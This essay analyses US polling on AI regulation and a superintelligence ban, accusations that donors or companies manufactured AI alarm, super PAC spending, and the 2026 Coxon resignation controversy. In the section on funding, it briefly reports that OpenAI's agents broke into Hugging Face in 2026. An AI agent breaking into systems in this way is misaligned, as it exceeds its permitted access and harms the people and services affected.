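Support for regulation is broader than support for slowing down, and it isn't found only in polls sponsored by campaign groups. The 2025 Gallup survey was sponsored by a group with the opposite interest, the Special Competitive Studies Project, which was founded by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and works to keep the United States ahead in technology. Vigers and Lall report that 80% wanted the government to keep its safety and data-security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI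 capabilities more slowly", while only 9% preferred speed with fewer rules. The question combined safety with data security, which is popular by itself, and asked about keeping rules instead of adding them. In a 2026 Fox News poll, 80% of voters thought regulation should put protecting the public first, and 19% chose promoting innovation.

Support was lower for a specific law. In December 2023, 48% of voters supported the European Union's AI Act after reading a description of it, according to the AI Policy Institute's *Poll*. People may dislike or not understand the details of a real law, so 80% support for rules in general doesn't guarantee a majority for any one bill.

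### A ban on superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, surveyed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it was proved "safe and controllable". It also reports that 73% preferred slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, while 5% wanted it "as quickly as possible".

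The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who want a safety test first. The institute gave separate figures for AI that matches human experts. Only 17% wanted a permanent ban on it, while 40% wanted to wait for proof of safety. Waiting for proof is easy to accept because it sounds like ordinary product testing. Few respondents are likely to have considered that it could amount to an indefinite ban, since nobody knows how to prove that such AI is safe.

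On 22 October 2025, days after releasing these results, the institute published its statement calling for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and there was "strong public buy-in". Because public support was one of the conditions, the institute's poll also served as evidence for its campaign. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone who had not chosen "as quickly as possible", including people with no firm view.

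The signatories were unusually varied. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, the actor Stephen Fry, Prince Harry and an AI adviser to the Pope. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) reported more than 800 signatures at launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the total soon passed 50,000.

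The signatories understood the statement differently. Stuart Russell wrote that it was a proposal to require adequate safety measures, not a ban "in the usual sense". Fry wrote that there was no need to pursue superintelligence. Critics, including the former White House adviser Dean Ball, objected that the statement gave no practical way to carry out a prohibition. This vagueness probably helped attract signatories who would disagree about an actual law, much as the poll's broad wording brought together people who would vote differently on one.

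### Does support survive competition with China?

The usual argument against slowing down is that China would take the lead. The best test of this argument comes from America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project founded by former House speaker Newt Gingrich. By mid-2024, it had asked voters the same question before and after raising the threat of Chinese dominance. The share who wanted policies that let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33%, but 50% still preferred limits.

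The argument therefore changed many respondents' minds, and a sustained political campaign might change more minds than one sentence in a survey did. But there was still no majority for speed, even in a poll whose sponsor had no history of campaigning for restraint.

Other surveys also found that Americans put AI safety ahead of competitiveness. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A year earlier, Change Research, where Swartz works, had found majority support for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive. In September 2026, about eight in ten Americans told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important aim for the government. *Most Americans think artificial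 intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 79% said it was important for the United States to stay ahead in AI. People don't necessarily think weaker rules are the way to do it. In January 2025, the AI Policy Institute (2025) asked respondents to choose between two ways to keep a lead over China. 45% preferred export controls and security requirements to hold China back, 25% preferred subsidies and lighter regulation at home, and 30% were unsure.

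One widely reported result is less informative. In a June 2024 poll by the same institute, reported by TIME, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to racing to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The question described the careful approach as keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so a voter mainly worried about China could easily have chosen it.

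None of these questions involved a sacrifice people would have to make themselves, such as paying more for a service or giving up a chatbot they use every day. Losing ground to China would hurt the country, but most respondents would hardly notice at first, so the polls don't measure how much personal inconvenience people would tolerate for safety.

### Using products they distrust

Americans' use of AI seems to contradict what they tell pollsters about it. According to The Next Web, 49% used chatbots in February 2026, up from about a third in 2024. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37% to 51% in the year to March 2026. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives also rose, and only 21% said they could trust the information it generated most or almost all of the time.

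People can sincerely distrust AI companies and still use their products, just as someone who drives to work can want speed limits and crash tests. Some employees use AI because their managers expect it, and a student who avoids it may fall behind classmates who use it. Using a chatbot to plan a holiday is also weak evidence of whether someone wants its maker to build superintelligence. But rising use suggests that distrust rarely makes people give up a convenient product, and so puts little commercial pressure on the companies.

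### How high does AI rank among voters' concerns?

Voters have put little political pressure on the companies either. In the AI Policy Institute's survey from Biden's presidency, 74% said regulating AI was an extremely or somewhat important part of public policy. But almost nobody names AI when they have to choose one issue. The *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026), conducted in May by the progressive polling group Navigator Research, found that 1% of 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts wanted Congress to make AI its top priority. A month later, Echelon Insights (2026), a firm founded by Republican pollsters, also found that 1% considered AI the country's biggest issue. Another 3% put it second, while 46% put the cost of living first or second.

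Open-ended questions give similar results. AP-NORC's *2026* (2025) reports that AI was not among the ten issues Americans named most often in December 2025 when asked what the government should work on in the coming year. When Pew Research Center (2026) asked voters in July what they wanted candidates for Congress to discuss, prices and affordability dominated the answers.

Those surveys came before Coxon's resignation, but voters' priorities were not very different in the November 2026 elections. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including healthcare, immigration and AI.

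Questions that allow only one answer understate AI's importance to voters, because those worried about losing work to AI may choose jobs or the economy instead. Such questions also understate AI's importance in polls about the causes of extinction. AI had become a local issue in some places by then, and Ortutay and Sanders note that data centres featured prominently in several major races. A candidate can win votes by opposing a data centre without mentioning superintelligence.

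Voters who cared about AI had no obvious party to support. AP-NORC found in September 2026 that 23% of respondents trusted the Democrats more to handle it, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

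## Has the alarm been exaggerated or promoted by interested parties?

Most Americans distrust AI companies, and some critics think people should also distrust the warnings about AI. They say that companies use talk of extinction to advertise themselves and shape regulation, that the press panicked, that the focus on extinction crowds immediate risks out of laws and research budgets, or that rich donors paid for the alarm. Few critics make all four charges, and some of them conflict.

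### Do the companies profit from the fear?

In October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball described extinction by AI as a story that the industry had imposed on everyone else, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*. On this view, Silicon Valley has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else understands, and the claim that those inventions could end the world flatters the inventors.

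Anthropic's Project Glasswing seems to fit the claim that interested parties promote alarm about AI. Huxiu's *谁在给我们制造 AI 焦虑* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, points out that Anthropic warned that AI had crossed a dangerous threshold and, on the same page, listed the price of access for 12 organisations, including Apple. The warning made the product look powerful, but Anthropic also gave up sales by keeping it off the general market, which makes it less likely that the warning was only advertising.

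Critics also accuse the companies of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The best evidence is Sam Altman's testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, when he said a new agency should license the most capable AI models. OpenAI could easily have afforded a licence that might have been too expensive for a small rival.

OpenAI's later record fits the charge less well. TIME reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied to weaken the European Union's AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill on catastrophic risk. The bill covered only the largest models, so it would have burdened the leading companies far more than newcomers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, partly because he feared it would burden the state's AI companies.

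In August 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz backed a new political network, Leading the Future, which planned to spend $100 million supporting politicians friendly to AI (Fortune, 2025). According to The Next Web (2026), the industry's political groups consistently want national rules that override state rules, and want to defeat lawmakers who push for tougher regulation. If the national rules are weak, that could itself be a form of regulatory capture. But people who wanted fear to produce strict regulation would be unlikely to spend so much to prevent it.

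The charge fits Anthropic better than any other company. It gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules. WYSU (2026) quoted Anthropic's stated reason, that the group "opposes federal efforts to freeze state progress without adequate federal safeguards". A company that presents itself as careful may find strict rules cheaper to follow than its rivals do. Anthropic may also believe its own warnings, and the donation is consistent with either motive.

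Johnston (2026) reports in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that after Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, all endorsed ways of "pacing" frontier AI. A slowdown that applied to everyone would protect the leading companies, but it would also delay the products their investors are paying for.

Critics disagree about the effects of fear about AI. In June 2023, the editors of *Nature* wrote that the image of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". Others say that fear leads to regulation, which large companies then exploit. These can't both be the main effect, and the rush of bills in Congress after Coxon's posts suggests that alarm makes regulation more likely.

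The claim about investment is also weak. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, note that funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion. They find no evidence that warnings caused the increase and consider ChatGPT a simpler explanation. They also point out that industries usually play down their dangers, as tobacco companies did.

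The comparison with tobacco is less reassuring than it looks. A tobacco company that admitted its product caused cancer could expect lawsuits from its customers, whereas nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened. An AI company can therefore admit to a distant danger with little legal risk while it disputes a present one. Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and two years later OpenAI denied in court that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. Both statements may be true, but a company's frankness about superintelligence is poor evidence of its frankness in general.

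Ball's stronger claim, that the industry imposed the story, largely reverses the order of events. Stephen Hawking and Nick Bostrom, both of whom Ball mentions, gave their warnings in 2014, before OpenAI existed. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are university professors. Eliezer Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down the work that these companies do, so he is unlikely to be promoting them. Yudkowsky and others developed their arguments on the online forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, wrote in 2024 that its ideas had heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka may have overstated his forum's importance, but the dates support his view that the ideas influenced the companies. The companies adopted a fear that already existed, then gave it far more publicity than its originators could.

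### Did the press panic?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who describes the coverage since 2023 as an "AI panic", thinks journalists offered the public a false choice between paradise and apocalypse, and favoured apocalypse because it sells. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* presents her evidence. Microsoft's chief technology officer said Kevin Roose's conversation with the Bing chatbot was among the most-read stories in *New York Times* history. A *Guardian* writer said an article on AI's worst cases had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best cases. In June 2023, TIME put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover, with the letters "AI" highlighted in "HUMANITY".

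Counts of newspaper articles don't reflect such differences in readership. Existential risk appeared in about 7% of the world news articles that reported harms from AI. If each article mentioning existential risk had drawn five times as many readers as each of the others, these articles would have had about 27% of the readership. The *Guardian* comparison involved only two articles, so the true figure could be very different, but existential risk may have had a larger share of the readership than of the articles.

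People also read eagerly about real dangers, so the coverage's popularity doesn't show that it was a panic. Calling it a panic implies that the reaction was out of proportion, and a critic needs some estimate of the danger to know that.

The technology journalist Karl Bode thinks the danger of extinction is close to zero. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) accused the press of hysteria after Coxon's resignation and objected that there was no evidence of software about to gain human-level awareness. This objection misses the argument he was attacking, which doesn't require awareness. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares compare a dangerous AI to a chess program, which pursues a win without being aware of anything. Bode did accept that automated hacking had become much faster and more widespread, and he thought this part of the fear was genuine.

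Bode and Ball make a stronger case when they complain that journalists questioned the warnings too little. In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that it was "not unreasonable" to put the chance of human extinction by AI within a decade above 10%. According to Ball, the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." She could have asked Hinton how he reached the figure, or what he would expect to see if it were too high.

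Weiss-Blatt wants journalists to ask who is giving a warning, which ideas shaped it, and who pays for the work. In particular, she wants them to mention effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and has directed much of its giving to AI safety. These questions would be useful for any source, but Weiss-Blatt mostly aims them at people who fear AI, on the grounds that optimists build things while pessimists try to stop them. Readers also need to know when an optimist owns shares in an AI company.

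### Do institutions neglect present harms?

In experiments, Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent sign that headlines about extinction made readers less worried about immediate risks. Governments and universities might respond differently because their committee time and research money are limited.

In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial told readers to stop talking about a future AI doomsday. It compared talk of extinction to a magician's sleight of hand that draws attention away from the real issues. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," it concluded, and it called for serious discussion of actual risks.

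The philosopher Huw Price replied in May 2024 with a principle he called "big bang, low bar". The worse a possible disaster, the smaller the probability at which people can no longer safely ignore it. Price illustrated this with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the night before that cold weather could make the seals on the booster rockets fail, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management claimed to aim for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA's engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100.

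Price wanted a much stricter standard for a technology that might kill everyone. He suggested the safety of commercial flights, about one serious accident in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on the risk. He concluded that the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss the danger, and that they have to be very sure, because a false alarm about AI would waste some time and money, but wrongly dismissing a real one could lose the world everything. Price thought *Nature*'s editors couldn't possibly have had the expertise to be that certain.

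One objection is that the same principle would let anyone halt anything by describing a terrible enough disaster. Price answered that this problem doesn't arise for AI because the experts' estimates are far from tiny. His case therefore depends on those estimates, and the experts disagree widely. The comparison with aviation is also loose, because one accident in 10 million is a rate per flight and it isn't clear what would count as one flight for AI.

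Price's principle is a good reason not to ignore the danger, but it doesn't answer the charge that extinction risk distracts from present harms. A government could accept that extinction deserves attention and still give it so much that it neglects people who are denied benefits today because of faulty software. Price argued that the same regulators need to handle both kinds of risk, and that focusing on only one would handicap them. That is sensible advice, but it would take evidence to establish whether institutions follow it.

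Swoboda and colleagues looked for evidence that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms. They broke the charge into four claims: that such talk increases investment in AI, that it lets executives dominate policy debates, that it lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and that it leads politicians to legislate for future systems instead of present ones. For each claim, they asked whether the effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether the effect would draw attention away from present harms.

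The claim about legislation is the easiest to check. In 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed the bill on catastrophic risk. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. Swoboda and colleagues also cite a 2023 analysis that found that organisations working on AI ethics kept their funding, and that public interest in the subject held steady or grew. They accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, spending a safety budget on cleaning training data to reduce bias would do little to stop a superintelligence.

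The evidence is suggestive but limited. One state's laws and one executive order are a small sample, and President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The analysis of funding came out in the year the alarm began, too soon to show a slow shift in budgets. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter. A better test would follow a set of public research funds for several years and compare their spending on bias, privacy and job losses with their spending on catastrophic risk.

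Money for distant dangers can also pay for work on present ones. The non-profit Redwood Research investigated how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, an immediate harm. Stan (2026) reported in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a foundation that spends heavily on preventing AI catastrophe.

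### Who paid for the alarm?

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly gives away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Weiss-Blatt says the biggest funders of the movements that warn about AI are Moskovitz, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency trader later convicted of fraud. She holds the three responsible for hundreds of organisations devoted to existential risk and complains that journalists rarely mention them.

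Some of this money goes to journalism. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism pays for fellowships that place reporters in newsrooms to cover AI. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of AI safety grants, lists $26.0 million in grants to the center between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving supplied $23.1 million and Tallinn $2.1 million, together 97% of the total. Tani's *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the center pledged another $10 million for coverage of AI by the end of 2027.

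Donors can influence coverage through these grants without dictating it, because a newsroom with a free AI reporter will publish more about AI. The grants don't show that donors decided what reporters wrote, since a newspaper can accept a fellow and keep control of the fellow's articles. Researchers could test for a stronger influence by comparing fellows' articles with those colleagues at the same newspapers wrote about the same events.

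Donors also paid for policy staff. Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, had funded fellows who worked on AI policy in congressional offices and federal agencies. The Future of Life Institute, which received more than half a billion dollars in cryptocurrency in 2021, ran its own poll on superintelligence in 2025 and has since put $8 million into a campaign for AI regulation. According to Huxiu, one of the campaign's advertisements features a mother talking about her child's suicide, and the campaign's public relations firm has recruited builders, teachers, parents and veterans to make videos.

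The charge that interested parties promoted the alarm is partly true. Rich donors who fear AI funded many of the organisations that spread the warning, including the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. But the money alone did little to raise public concern. The institute had its fortune by 2021, and Pew found almost no change in Americans' concern about AI between that year and December 2022. Concern rose after ChatGPT had given people a reason to pay attention to the warnings.

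It is also unclear what these donors stand to gain. Moskovitz and Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, as Ough noted, and would say they did so to help steer a more responsible company. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of their wealth now depends on AI. Such donors might favour rules that suit Anthropic. But a ban on superintelligence or a long pause would probably make them poorer, so self-interest is a weak explanation for grants to people who demand either.

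### Money for the opposite message

The industry has spent heavily in the other direction since 2025. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, American political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. It and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is more than five times what Tarbell received in five years, though the money was for elections rather than journalism.

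Much of the money in the Leading the Future network is hard to trace. NOTUS reported that the network said it had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found only $50.8 million in its election filings. Part of the difference may be money held by an affiliated non-profit, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by The Intercept, which found that Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware. A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules.

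Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported Build American AI's plans for a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign in favour of federal rather than state rules. The group's advertisements asked people to help American AI "beat China" and to leave their contact details, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Huxiu reported that the group also offered online creators $5,000 for an optimistic post.

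Supporters of regulation are also well funded. Public First, a rival network with no connection to the British polling firm of that name, formed in response to Leading the Future. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, said it had raised $80 million by the end of June 2026, according to a press article that Rep. Lieu's office reposted. Apart from Anthropic's $20 million, most of the donors are unknown, since this group doesn't have to name them either. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Amodei himself gave $1 million to Public First. Fortune (2026) reported that by late June, groups favouring safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on elections, and groups favouring faster innovation had spent $22 million.

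The two networks spent $21.3 million on one Democratic primary, for a New York seat in Congress. Alex Bores, who had written a state AI regulation bill, lost that primary in June. He told The Intercept that the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. In November, most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs had backed also lost, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Candidates lose for many reasons, so these results are weak evidence of what voters think of AI, but they suggest that neither side can secure the outcome it wants through spending alone.

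This election money cannot explain why concern rose in 2023, because neither network existed until 2025. It may affect opinion from now on.

### September 2026

Three days before Coxon resigned, the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder posted a video saying that a lobbying firm had offered her money to tell viewers that AI would kill them. The firm wouldn't name its client, so viewers can't find out who was behind the offer. It had already written the script, which specified the papers to cite and how frightened she should look. Hossenfelder refused, and said that other people were paying for optimistic videos in the same way.

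When Coxon's posts spread, critics were ready to suspect a campaign. Parker Thayer, who had complained that the campaigners shared funders, also pointed out that their accounts had spread the posts within minutes. This is weak evidence of a plan, since friends and colleagues with the same worry would share such news quickly anyway.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon was sincere and technically gifted, but said that he had belonged to a movement that fears AI before he worked for OpenAI or Anthropic. If so, Coxon's fear did not come from what he saw there, though many reports implied it did, and his resignation is weaker evidence about the companies.

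The news site Pirate Wires then alleged that a public relations firm had booked Coxon's interviews, although he had said that he wasn't working with any outside organisation. SmokingJoe (2026), in *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar after going public*, reposted the claim, which rests on anonymous sources. If it is true, Coxon misled people about his publicity, but that would not show that he misled them about AI.

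Supporters of regulation made the same accusation against their opponents. Johnston collected more than 10,000 posts on X that attacked people who warn about AI, and found that many of the busiest accounts belonged to political groups, investors and commentators with links to the industry or the White House. The attacks rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Trump posted that fears of AI taking over the world were "a HOAX".

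Johnston's method was almost certain to find a pattern of this kind, because he searched for attacks on AI safety, and people with money in AI have an obvious reason to make them. A similar search for posts praising Coxon would probably have turned up many employees of AI safety groups. Johnston acknowledged that those groups were also well funded, and that some of the loudest critics had no known links to the industry. His article appeared in Model Republic, a publication of the Midas Project, which campaigns for more oversight of AI companies.

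Better evidence of payment came in November. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* traced links that more than 80 influencers on X had shared over the previous year or so. The links passed through a web address that appears to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing company that pays creators for each click or sign-up. Most of the linked articles took the industry's side, attacked "AI doomers" or accused Anthropic and OpenAI of being "woke". Only three urged caution about AI. Hardly any of the posts mentioned payment. One of those few named Build American AI, but the links don't show who paid for most of the campaigns.

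### What a motive can show

A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Coxon said that executives privately admit to being afraid. Nobody outside those conversations can check this, so people reasonably ask what he had to gain by saying it.

A speaker's motive affects how much a warning should count as evidence. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and an independent expert has an 80% chance of giving a warning if it is real and a 20% chance if it isn't. After hearing the warning, the listener should raise the estimate to about 17% (0.04 ÷ 0.23). If the warning comes from a paid speaker who would give it in either case, it provides no evidence, and the estimate should stay at 5%.

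However, the estimate of the danger shouldn't fall below 5%, a mistake made by many people who allege paid campaigns. Proof that a donor paid for a warning cancels the weight the speaker's word had added, but it isn't evidence that the danger is smaller than people thought before. Likewise, if someone offering reassurance owns shares in an AI company, that is a reason to discount the reassurance, but it isn't evidence that the danger is greater.

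Motives matter much less when a speaker offers an argument or a document instead of testimony. Anyone can examine Yudkowsky's claim that training gives AI systems goals their makers didn't intend, and Tallinn's donations to people who agree with the claim don't make it stronger or weaker. The exit agreements that Vox published would have been just as damaging to OpenAI if a competitor had leaked them.
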